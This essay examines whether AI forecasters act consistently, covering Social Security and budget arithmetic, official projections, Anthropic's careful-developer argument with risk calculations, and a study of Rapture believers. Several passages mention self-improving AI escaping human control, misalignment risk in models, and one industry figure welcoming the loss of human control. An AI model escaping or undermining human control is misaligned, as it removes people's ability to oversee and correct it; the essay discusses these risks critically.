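Some job forecasts imply annual productivity growth far above 5%. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. About 163 million Americans have jobs. If no new jobs appeared and the remaining 63 million or so workers produced as much as all 163 million do now, output per worker would have to grow by about 10% a year. U.S. productivity growth averaged just under 3% a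 year from 1947 to 1973, and unemployment was low for most of that time.

Baker proposes shorter hours in response to such a boom. Germans and the French work 20% to 25% fewer hours a year than Americans, and he suggests requiring employers to pay overtime rates after 34 or 36 hours a week instead of 40. As a crude approximation, he says, 20% fewer hours per worker means 20% more jobs. (It would be 25%, since five people would be doing the work of four.) In the case where employers need 28% fewer hours, everyone could keep a job by working 29 hours a week instead of 40, though whether they could live on the income would depend on their hourly pay.

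### Wages and the payroll tax

Baker's rule for inflation also involves pay:

inflation ≈ wage growth − productivity growth

If a worker's pay rises by 7% and the worker produces 5% more, the labour cost of each product rises by about 2%. The product's price rises by roughly the same amount, as long as workers' share of income stays the same. Suppose instead that each year productivity grows by 5%, wages by only 3.6%, and prices by 2%. Employers would keep the difference, and after ten years workers' share of national income would fall from 58% to about 42%.

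Social Security would gain nothing from such a boom. The payroll tax supplied 91.3% of its revenue in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security*. In the example, the economy would be 39% larger than projected but total wages would be the same, so the tax would raise the same amount. If AI also eliminated jobs, it would raise less. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* shows that the programme took in $1,449 billion in 2025 and cost $1,609 billion. A 10% fall in taxed pay would have widened the shortfall from $160 billion to about $290 billion.

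Baker claimed in 2024 that the shortfall would vanish "if average wages rose anywhere near as fast as productivity". On that condition his argument works well, because revenue rises with wages immediately, while the pensions of people who have already retired rise only with prices. He also has a good answer to the complaint that the number of workers per retiree will fall by 15%, from 2.7 to 2.3, by 2035. A decade of productivity growth at just 1.6% a year would keep output per retiree at today's level.

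Baker calculates that if workers in 2035 are 10% more productive than expected, and their pay reflects it, the government could raise the payroll tax by four percentage points and still leave them 6% better off. He called four points far more than the programme needed, but the Center for Retirement Research's *Social Security's Financial Outlook* (2026) now puts the rise that would close the 75-year gap at 4.42 points. Faster wage growth would narrow that gap.

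The historical evidence on whether pay rises with productivity is mixed. An op-ed in DC Journal says that productivity rose by 122% and typical workers' pay by 95% from 1948 to 1979, but that productivity has risen by 86% since then and typical workers have received far less than half of the gains. Baker replies that average pay has largely kept up with productivity, and that the typical worker fell behind because so much went to chief executives and other high earners. But Social Security doesn't tax earnings above a yearly limit, so it collects nothing more when a chief executive gets a raise. The taxed share of earnings fell substantially between 1983 and 2000 and has roughly levelled off since, according to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026). If AI mainly enriched people who are already well paid, average wages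 could keep pace with productivity while the pension fund fell behind.

If AI made the economy 39% larger than expected and most of the gain went to profits, Congress could tax profits to pay for pensions. So someone who predicts an AI boom can reasonably worry that the payroll tax will raise too little, but not that the country will be too poor to look after its old people.

### Whether anyone holds both views

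Baker mainly criticizes publications, but a newspaper can report conflicting forecasts without any of its writers being inconsistent. If it interviews Altman about job loss on Monday and a demographer about empty schools on Tuesday, it is reporting what each of them thinks. In June, for example, the Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic fertility projections* quoted a researcher named Stone, who expects low birth rates to bring fewer workers and slower growth. He isn't responsible for Altman's predictions. A fairer complaint is that readers seldom learn that the two forecasts conflict, though some journalists do point it out. Vox's *Which matters more for the economy — babies or robots?* calls the two predictions "seemingly contradictory".

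Elon Musk is a better target for this critique because he makes both claims himself. He has long warned that low birth rates threaten civilisation, and he also says that AI and robots will make work optional. But he would contradict himself only if his worry about births were about a shortage of workers, and a person can want humanity to keep having children for other reasons.

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, discusses both job loss and worker shortages while holding one position. In a paper quoted by Fortune (2024), he predicts that without a massive change in immigration policy, rich countries "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs". He calls this "a demographic fact" because everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 has already been born. Birth records show how many people will be available to work, but they don't establish his whole prediction, because the number of workers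 employers will want in 2053 depends on what machines can do by then.

The two trends may also be connected. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), Autor, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues later found that countries and regions with lower birth rates produce more patents for labour-saving technology, and that productivity grows faster where young workers are scarce. They argue that this scarcity pushes companies to automate. If so, a forecaster might expect a shortage of workers first, then fewer jobs as companies automate.

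Timing also matters for the other worries. A hospital that can't find nurses this year needs them now, whatever AI can do in 2040, and immigrants can start work within months. A baby born today won't finish college until the late 2040s. In Scott Alexander's most likely scenario, AI takes more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. Anyone who shares that forecast can sensibly support immigration to fill today's vacancies, but has little reason to fear that today's low birth rate will leave employers short of staff. Baker's charge is therefore much stronger for births than for immigration.

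Shortages and layoffs can also happen in the same year. Fortune (2026) argues that the worst shortages are in healthcare, construction and skilled trades, which AI is least likely to disrupt, and cites a federal projection that the country could lack over 140,000 full-time physicians. The argument is stronger for roofers than for physicians, since diagnosis isn't manual work. A laid-off accountant can't fill a vacancy for an electrician without years of training. But this is a weaker defence of predicting a lasting shortage, because if AI permanently closed off most office careers, more young people would become electricians.

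Most of these replies wouldn't help someone who was certain of both mass job loss and a permanent worker shortage, but few serious analysts are certain of either. If an analyst gives mass job loss a 20% chance, a programme to train nurses loses at most a fifth of its expected benefit, because the country may well need more nurses in the other 80% of futures. The case for repairing Social Security hardly weakens, because under current law mass layoffs would make its finances worse. An analyst who put mass job loss at 90% would find it much harder to explain a column about the shortage of workers.

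### How official forecasts treat AI

CBO's forecast includes both AI and a shortage of workers. It expects productivity to grow faster as businesses adopt generative AI, and the labour supply to grow slowly as the population ages. For 2027 and 2028, it lists AI among the factors that support economic growth and lower immigration among those that offset it, and forecasts growth of about 1.8% a year.

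An economist who accepts CBO's projections can worry about debt and ageing without contradiction, because the projected effect of AI is tiny. CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity in the business sector, or about 1% over a decade. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (CBO, 2026) projects that unemployment will fall from 4.6% in 2026 to 4.2% in 2032. The share of adults who work or look for work is projected to fall from 62.5% to 61.9% by 2036, which CBO attributes to changes in the make-up of the population.

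Other forecasters disagree with CBO in both directions. The Trump administration expects faster growth, at 3.0% a year, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office’s Updated Projections*. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that CBO should not count on AI yet. CBO first included an adjustment for AI in its baseline in February 2026, and CSIS thinks that recent productivity gains look more like the result of companies shedding workers they had held on to since the pandemic.

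The Social Security trustees leave even less room for an AI boom. Their best estimate is that productivity will grow by 1.63% a year in the long run. The programme's actuaries derive this mainly from history, with 2% for businesses and farms and zero for government and nonprofits. The trustees also publish a favourable and an unfavourable set of assumptions:

| Long-run assumption | Favourable | Best estimate | Unfavourable |
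|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth per year | 1.93% | 1.63% | 1.33% |
| Unemployment | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Workers' share of GDP from 2035 | 62.0% | 61.2% | 60.5% |

One of these sets pairs high productivity growth with low unemployment, and the other pairs low productivity growth with high unemployment. People who predict that AI will take jobs expect high productivity growth and high unemployment together, which neither set covers. They also tend to expect income to shift from workers to owners, whereas the Social Security Trustees assume that workers' share, about 58.0% in 2025, will rise even in the unfavourable set. If that share stayed at its 2025 level, workers would earn about 5% less in 2035 than in the best estimate, even if GDP matched that estimate.

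Births affect the trustees' results much more. This year the trustees lowered their long-run assumption from 1.90 children per woman to 1.75, which was the largest reason the programme's projected 75-year deficit grew from 3.82% of taxed pay to 4.42%. Much of that deficit depends on how many people will be working in the second half of this century, and forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy by 2040 would put little trust in any estimate of that. The trustees are consistent, since they never predicted an AI boom, but a commentator who predicted one and then cited the 4.42% as a reason to panic about birth rates would be making the mistake Baker describes.

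Many think tanks don't hold views as institutions, which makes it hard to show that they contradict themselves. The Carnegie Endowment, for instance, published *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), which sets out three views of the future of work, with a notice that Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy. A colleague of Tawil's who writes about ageing doesn't have to agree with any of the three. Nobody seems to have studied systematically whether individual researchers who expect transformative AI soon bring that forecast into their work on pensions, housing or defence.

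### Probabilities and scenarios

Some budget economists have begun to estimate how AI would affect the federal budget as a whole. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, found that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%. But other effects of AI could offset more than half of that improvement. People might live longer and draw pensions for more years, laid-off workers would claim benefits, income would shift to lightly taxed capital, interest rates could rise, and an arms race could push up defence spending. Reason (2026) puts the cost of displaced workers alone at 15% to 40% of the new tax revenue, or about $250 billion a year by 2036 on a middle assumption. These estimates support a weaker version of Baker's claim, in which an AI boom shrinks the debt problem but doesn't remove it.

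*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) looks 30 years ahead. It starts from the long-term projection of the Congressional Budget Office, which Douglas Elmendorf ran from 2009 to 2015. Debt reaches 175% of GDP in that projection, to which the paper adds four scenarios for AI.

| Scenario | Change in number of workers | GDP after 30 years, compared with CBO | Debt after 30 years |
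|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's projection | – | – | 175% of GDP |
| Everyone's income rises in proportion | None | 16% higher | 136% |
| Only the top fifth gain | None | 16% higher | 126% |
| Only the top fifth gain, and some jobs are lost | 2% fewer | 16% higher | About 126% |
| Owners of capital take all the gains, and many jobs are lost | 6% fewer | 35% higher | 126% |

In the last scenario the economy gains about twice as much as in the two before it, but the debt is no lower because the extra income is taxed at a lower rate. Dynan and her co-authors estimate that the government collects about 26% of the income of the top fifth on average, but would collect only about 15% of the extra income from capital. If highly paid workers shared in the same gains, debt would fall to about 81% of GDP, below today's level, which would nearly fix the debt problem instead of leaving much of it in place.

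The debt figures for the first scenario are also fragile. Of its 39-point improvement, 30 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. This would require Congress to let retirees fall further behind workers and many programmes shrink relative to the rest of the economy. Dynan and her colleagues doubt Congress would do this, because lawmakers have kept revenue and much of spending roughly steady as a share of GDP for decades.

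In the paper, "major permanent job displacement" means a loss of 6% of workers, or about 10 million people. Sanders's aides warned of nearly ten times as many. So even economists who take AI seriously enough to build scenarios around it have not worked out the budget for the most alarming forecasts.

They also decline to give the scenarios probabilities, which they consider "exceedingly difficult". This is honest, but it makes the exercise less useful for decisions. An analyst who gives a 20% chance to productivity growth of 5% a year, and an 80% chance to 1.5%, has an average forecast of 2.2%. The analyst could defend using 1.5% in a report on the debt, as the most likely outcome, if the report mentioned the 20% chance of faster growth. But an analyst who gives speeches about the end of work could not defend leaving that chance out of every report on debt, pensions and immigration.

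Forecasters can also avoid false contradictions by stating their assumptions. Bharat Chandar, one of the economists behind the August study of young workers, does this in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. His forecasts of AI's effect on work "hold all else fixed", and he adds that everything else has no chance of staying on its current path for ever. A demographer's forecast of a labour shortage usually assumes that technology keeps improving at its usual pace. These two forecasts need not conflict, because each describes what happens if something else doesn't change. They seem to contradict each other when a politician or columnist drops the assumptions and repeats both as predictions.

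Legislators have to choose policies before they know which scenario they are in. Elmendorf told The Center Square in July that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending. He and his co-authors suggest starting with small programmes that would be useful in several scenarios, such as wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when a laid-off worker takes a lower-paid job. Congress could expand them if the worst forecasts came true. It could also pass laws under which help for displaced workers would begin automatically once unemployment stayed above a set level.

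A trigger would be especially useful for the retirement age, where the two worries lead to opposite policies. Congress has raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, partly because an ageing country needs people to work longer. If AI left too few jobs, Dynan and her colleagues think Congress might want to lower the age again, so that older workers would retire and free up jobs for younger ones. A legislator who fears both outcomes could vote to raise the age further in gradual steps, with a clause that suspends the increase if unemployment stays above 8% for two years.

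## Building, or working for, the technology one warns about

A columnist who leaves AI out of an article on pensions does little harm. The charge of inconsistency is more serious against people who build AI while warning that it may kill everyone or put much of the workforce out of a job. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, writes that people commonly respond to such warnings by asking, "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?"

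In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Safety Briefing* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Three other Anthropic leaders also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). But the statement gives no probability of extinction and does not include a call to stop building AI, so signatories could continue that work without breaking a commitment made in it.

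In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This is his best-known forecast about jobs, and Pathless Path's *Why is everyone in AI talking about the end of work?* (2025) quotes it with similar remarks by the heads of Ford and OpenAI. Unemployment is still far below 10%, but the forecast period runs until May 2030.

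Allison Morrow of CNN, whom Belshaw quotes in *In this as-yet fictional world, “cancer is cured*, compared Amodei to the head of a soda company announcing that better soda-making would ruin the global economy. People would assume that such a person was lying or had lost touch with reality. But soda has no benefits comparable to those Amodei expects from AI. In the future he described, 20% of people have no job, cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year. Someone who expects all of this can believe in the job losses and still think AI is worth building. Critics may call building it callous, but doing so is not a sign that he doubts his forecast. Building AI is harder to defend this way when the forecast is extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits.

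In 2023 Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, but the center has since criticized his company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

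Soares and Hendrycks both signed, and Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible did too. The signatories agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit its warnings, but they can't all draw the same conclusion. Soares thinks the warnings are true and wants Anthropic to change its conduct, while an accelerationist presumably has no objection to the conduct and would rather Anthropic stopped issuing the warnings.

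### What the builders say in private

In the interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026), journalist Jasmine Sun describes speaking off the record with researchers at the leading AI companies, for about an hour each. When she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school, almost all of them said they had no idea. They called it a scary time and doubted that many jobs would be left. She says the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect mass job displacement within a few years.

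Her interviewees were friends, acquaintances and strangers, not a survey sample. But they gained no publicity by talking to her, so their answers are better evidence of what researchers believe than a chief executive's statements on television.

Sun found several reasons why they keep building. Many think the benefits, such as cures for all diseases, justify the harm along the way. Many believe somebody will build superintelligence regardless, and that they can do the most good at the leading companies. Others want to secure money for their families before a "permanent underclass" forms.

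The last of these motives, money, is consistent with believing the forecast about jobs. Under the saving rule used earlier, someone who expects their wages to stop for good in ten years should save most of their income now, and a highly paid job with shares in an AI company is a good way to do that. *Pathless Path* finds it odd that some of the best-paid knowledge workers expect their own jobs to be among the first that AI automates. If they do expect this, they have good reason to earn as much as they can in the meantime. Money is a much worse explanation for why someone would work on something they expect to kill everyone, because the money would soon be useless.

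A few influential people in the field don't mind if humans lose control. One told Sun that he worried more about a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", by which he meant people. Someone with those values can predict the end of human control and work towards it without being inconsistent. Sun thinks this view is uncommon inside the companies, but critics can still go badly wrong if they assume that everyone wants the same future.

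### The careful-developer argument

The main reply to the charge is that refusing to build AI would not stop other companies from building it, so a more careful company may lower the risk by taking part. Coxon, who rejects this reasoning, says people at Anthropic believe that nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company that declines to build AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a company can be careful and still succeed commercially, so that rivals have to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), argues that the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model,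 how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei therefore rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

Whether this works depends on how much safer the careful company is and how much it speeds up the race. Suppose that without it, the first superhuman AI would have a 20% chance of causing human extinction. The careful company enters and has a 40% chance of building that AI first. Its version would be half as dangerous, with a 10% chance of extinction. The overall risk is then

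0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

Four percentage points is a huge gain, equal to 320 million expected deaths avoided. But one more strong competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the hurry raises each developer's risk by a quarter, the careful company's AI has a 12.5% chance of causing extinction and its rivals' AI has a 25% chance:

0.4 × 12.5% + 0.6 × 25% = 20%

The whole gain has disappeared. In general, entering lowers the risk only if

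(1 + a)(1 − sc) < 1

where *s* is the company's chance of being first, *c* is how much safer its AI would be than a rival's, and *a* is the proportional rise in everyone's risk from the faster race.

| Chance of being first | How much safer | Rise in everyone's risk | Overall risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company stays out | – | – | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | None | 16% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 17.6% |
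| 40% | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 22.4% |
| 40% | 10% | None | 19.2% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 21.1% |

Suppose that each extra year of preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. A company that is 50% safer could then bring superhuman AI forward by just over two years before doing more harm than good. For a company that is only 10% safer, the limit is less than five months.

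The table leaves out Amodei's race to the top. If the company's example makes its rivals 10% safer, the overall risk in the fourth row falls from 20% to 18.5%, and in the last row from 21.1% to 19.8%. So even a company that is barely safer than its rivals can do some good if they copy it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that the strategy is deeply flawed, but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

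### How much safer, and how much faster

Nobody can yet measure how dangerous each company's superhuman AI would be, and the available comparisons cover current practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. So the value of Anthropic's presence depends partly on which company would otherwise be leading. The improvement might be small if that company is OpenAI, and is probably bigger if it is xAI or DeepSeek.

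A good record with today's models may not carry over to more capable ones, either. In October METR, a group that evaluates AI models, judged that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That finding is reassuring about present models but provides little evidence about whether Anthropic's methods would work on a much more capable one.

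The evidence on speed is less favorable to Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for the industry to slow down while his company was winning the race and preparing to go public. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's prospectus presents self-improving AI as central to the business and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei says that the race to the top works far better when the careful company is at the frontier. He may be right, but a company at the frontier also puts the most pressure on everyone else to hurry. Its good influence and the pressure it creates grow together, and the argument over Anthropic is largely about which grows faster.

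Every company can also use this reasoning at the same time. If three companies each decide they are the careful one, and each raises everyone's risk by 10%, the increases compound to 33%. Each can sincerely believe that the others would race anyway, even though its own work is part of why they race.

Whether Anthropic should stop now is a separate question from whether it should have started. CA23 estimates that Anthropic is likely to end up less than a month ahead. If it shut down tomorrow, its rivals might reach the same point within weeks, so the world would gain little time and lose a comparatively careful competitor. But the short lead also weakens the plan that CA23 attributes to Anthropic, which is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. If each year of preparation cut the risk by a tenth, a one-month pause would lower a 20% risk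 to about 19.8%.

### What a careful developer should be doing

Someone who accepts the careful-developer argument should want everyone to slow down together, even if they refuse to stop alone. A fair test of Anthropic's sincerity is therefore whether it helps make a joint slowdown possible, and its record on this is mixed.

City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports, in Anthropic's favour, that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. But in February the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitments to pause on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility.

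A leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress is harder to defend. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger than the main rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. A company that says it can't stop AI development alone should want governments to be able to stop everyone, so setting a high bar for that is better evidence of inconsistency than the fact that Anthropic builds AI. Amodei told Calvin that the company could have handled the bill better.

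He also answered with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money or political favour:

- It supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular.
- It put aggressive filters on biological questions and delayed its Mythos model.
- It clashed with the Pentagon, backed export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China.
- It pledged 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

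Five per cent of the company was worth about $75 billion at the price of the share offering. Mowshowitz agrees that these steps were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. The steps make it hard to believe that the company's concern for safety is pure pretence, but they don't show that its presence makes the world safer. A company can spend heavily on safety and still do more harm by speeding up the race than the spending offsets.

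Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure what is right for someone who really could build superintelligence more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that make the race seem necessary. He also criticises Amodei for evasion. When a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether he believed that AI could kill all humans, he changed the subject, and later said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", which is hard to reconcile with the 25% he has given elsewhere.

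### Forecasts as marketing

The rival explanation is that alarming forecasts are good for business. *Pathless Path* argues that each frightening claim by a chief executive brings a wave of press coverage and makes funding seem more urgent, while young researchers gain status from bold predictions. Morrow noticed that Amodei's forecast about jobs came days after Anthropic released a major new model. Sun says that for five years the leading companies emphasized risk in their messaging to attract talent and investors.

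The explanation fits job forecasts better than it fits warnings of extinction. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted in Willison (2025), says AI companies promise investors that a boss will replace you with AI, keep half your salary and pay the other half to the AI company. A warning that AI will take half of all entry-level office jobs is close to a sales pitch for that product. It would be strange to sell a product by warning that it may kill its buyers, although such a warning does imply that the product is powerful.

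Anthropic wrote its prospectus for investors, so it offers a partial test of whether AI companies talk about extinction to attract them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to disclose risks, so the warning proves little by itself. But Mowshowitz found that the warning was brief, and that Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company. If talk of extinction attracted investors, one would expect more of it in the prospectus.

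Coxon's testimony is also evidence against the view that the warnings are marketing. He says that executives and senior researchers often soften their words for the press, and that he has heard the same people express fear in private. Someone faking alarm for publicity would sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon is only one witness, but he had just left the company and was attacking it, so he had no obvious reason to vouch for his former colleagues' honesty. Amodei was also working on AI risks by 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic and gained a financial interest in it.

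A forecast can attract money even if nobody made it for that purpose. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus complains that people who wanted to slow AI down gave the companies "essentially free publicity" by insisting that it would soon change the world. By calling this an own goal, he implies that they didn't intend it. The profit Anthropic makes from its warnings is therefore weak evidence about why it gives them.

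Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different behaviour. If the forecasts are marketing, forecasters should promote them more before a round of fundraising and less when they start to encourage regulation. The forecasts should also be more alarming in public than in private messages, and staff who have sold their shares should lose interest in them. Sincere forecasts should not change in these ways. Several people are now suing AI companies over loss of control of their systems, and such lawsuits sometimes make internal messages public. How far to discount a forecast because the forecaster profits from it is a separate question, discussed later.

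### Hiring people while forecasting the end of their jobs

Companies that predict AI will automate programming and office work still employ programmers and office staff. Critics ask why a company would hire a person for a job that AI is about to do.

One reason is that partial automation can increase the demand for workers. Suppose AI doubles what each programmer can produce, and the price of software halves. If customers then buy three times as much software, employers need 50% more programmers, but if customers buy only one and a half times as much, employers need 25% fewer. The outcome depends on how much demand grows when the price falls, and an AI company with too few engineers for all its projects would want much more software if it became cheaper to produce.

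A company could be right to keep hiring engineers for years and then abruptly stop, as Anthropic's own figures illustrate. Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks, a fact Calvin includes in his list of complaints, and people lead the other 74%. If the total number of tasks doubled, people would lead 48% more tasks than they did before Claude led any. If Claude's share then rose to 75%, they would lead half as many as they did originally. At 100%, people would have no tasks to lead, however much the company grew.

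Salaries are also a small expense for such a company. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A thousand extra engineers at an assumed $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year, or about 0.1% of the computing commitment. They would be worth hiring even if they made the chips only slightly more productive and had nothing left to do in two years.

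The number of people a company hires is very weak evidence of whether it believes its forecast. Whom it hires, and on what terms, is better evidence. Amodei's prediction was about entry-level jobs, so a company that believed him would favour experienced staff over trainees, avoid programmes that take five years to bring a benefit, and plan for a smaller workforce later. A critic could reasonably call the company inconsistent if it recruited thousands of graduates for long careers in routine office work.

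Ordinary employers are a better test of the forecast, since few of them are growing as fast as an AI company. The 19% employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs fits the direction of Amodei's prediction but is much smaller. *Pathless Path* suggests why the damage might stay limited. Accountants today do almost none of the tasks that accountants did 40 years ago, yet there are still accountants. People who forecast the end of a job may be right that its tasks will disappear but wrong that the job will too. That mistake would be no reason to call them insincere.

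### People who changed course

Some people have left AI companies over these fears, contrary to critics who say that nobody acts on them. Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities. He now calls for agreements between American companies to slow down, and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. He resigned ten weeks before the share offering, but employees who leave usually keep the shares they have already earned, so it is hard to know how much the decision cost him.

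Other signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* have changed sides or given up other work. Gretchen Krueger is a former OpenAI researcher. Connor Leahy, who co-founded and ran the AI company Conjecture, is now a director at the campaign group ControlAI. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, which seeks to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

Once the people who think their work makes things worse have resigned, the remaining staff are mostly those who see less danger, trust the careful-developer argument or value the money. A critic who looks only at current employees will therefore find few who act on extreme fears, even if many former employees did so by leaving.

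Some people move from AI-risk organizations to AI companies. Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, to help shape the character of Anthropic's models. The careful-developer argument is easier to make for him than for a pretraining researcher. One employee hardly affects which company wins, so the argument depends on whether their own work mainly makes AI safer or more powerful. If somebody equally good would have taken a pretraining job anyway, taking it or giving it up makes little difference to the world.

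Sun expects employees who have become rich from share offerings to donate billions of dollars to work on AI. Someone could reasonably stay at a company they have doubts about in order to give the money away, but the same plan is also a convenient excuse for getting rich, and nobody can tell which it is until the person donates.

### Doctorow's challenge

In April, Doctorow, who campaigns against the power of technology companies, put a different challenge to people worried about AI. He had just appeared on stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who fears that it will become superhuman and dangerous. Bengio argued that the mere possibility of disaster made it irresponsible not to act. He wants an international consortium to build safe, open AI as a public good.

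In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow likens this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as if God exists because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. He objects by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says the industry has already spent more than $1.4 trillion, and that if another $2–3 trillion doesn't produce a godlike machine, its backers will ask for more.

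It is a good question for anyone who makes forecasts without dates, but Doctorow puts it to the wrong people. The trillions come from companies trying to build superhuman AI, while Bengio wants to make it safe. Bengio's argument also isn't much like Pascal's, which is suspect because it works however small the probability is. Spending money on a 10% risk of extinction makes sense without infinite stakes. Doctorow thinks current methods will not lead to intelligence, which is increasingly hard to defend when Claude leads a quarter of the development work at Anthropic.

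Doctorow then offers a "side-bet" that, unlike deBoer's bet, involves no money. He regards corporations as artificial life forms that have already escaped human control. If people worried about AI think the world needs international digital public goods to restrain a future AI, he says, they should first help him build the ones it needs now to free people from the big technology companies. If the AI threat remains afterwards, he will help them fight it.

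The offer is generous and partly sensible. Weaker technology companies might find it harder to race, and worriers who agree with him about corporate power could gain an ally. But replacing the world's office software and tractor firmware first suits only people who think they have plenty of time, and someone who expects superhuman AI within ten years doesn't think so. They could turn him down because of that forecast, so a refusal wouldn't suggest that they doubt it.

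### Why the forecast does not imply violence

Some critics go further and say that anyone who truly expected AI to kill everyone would attack the people building it. Sun describes two attacks that may make this sound plausible: a petrol bomb thrown at Altman's house and shots fired at the home of a politician who had backed a data centre. She treats them as part of a wider public anger at corporate power, among people who feel they have no other say.

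The claim depends on the assumption that a large enough danger justifies anything that might reduce it. Most people reject that assumption, whatever they think about AI. Killing or maiming people is wrong, and a frightening forecast doesn't make it right, especially when the forecaster may be mistaken. Violence would also probably fail, because several companies in several countries know how to build these systems, and they would replace whoever was hurt and continue with better security. It would also wreck the cause. A slowdown requires cooperation from voters, governments and AI researchers, and few of them would side with a movement that tried to murder its opponents.

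Many people believe that factory farming is an enormous atrocity. Hardly any of them attack farmers, but nobody concludes from this that they secretly approve of factory farming.

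## Earlier doomsday predictions where behaviour was measured

In May 2011 four economists tested whether people who predicted the end of the world believed it. Harold Camping, president of the Christian broadcaster Family Radio, had announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May. He said God would take the saved to Heaven that day, and everyone else would live through five months of earthquakes and chaos until God destroyed the Earth on 21 October. Camping found the year by counting 7,000 years from Noah's flood, which he dated to 4990 BC, and insisted there was "no longer any question" about it. Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

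Camping's followers expected money to be useless after 21 May, whether in Heaven or on a ruined Earth. In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues used this to measure the followers' beliefs, offering them a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum in four weeks, after the date had passed.

### Five dollars now or $500 after the Rapture

The researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on the two Sundays before the last weekend. Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. Coin tosses decided whether the choices would count. If they did, a researcher drew a ball from a bag. Participants who had circled the amount on the ball got a cheque for that amount, dated four weeks ahead, and the others got a $5 cheque they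 could cash immediately. The circles didn't affect which ball was drawn, so nobody could gain by misstating their preferences.

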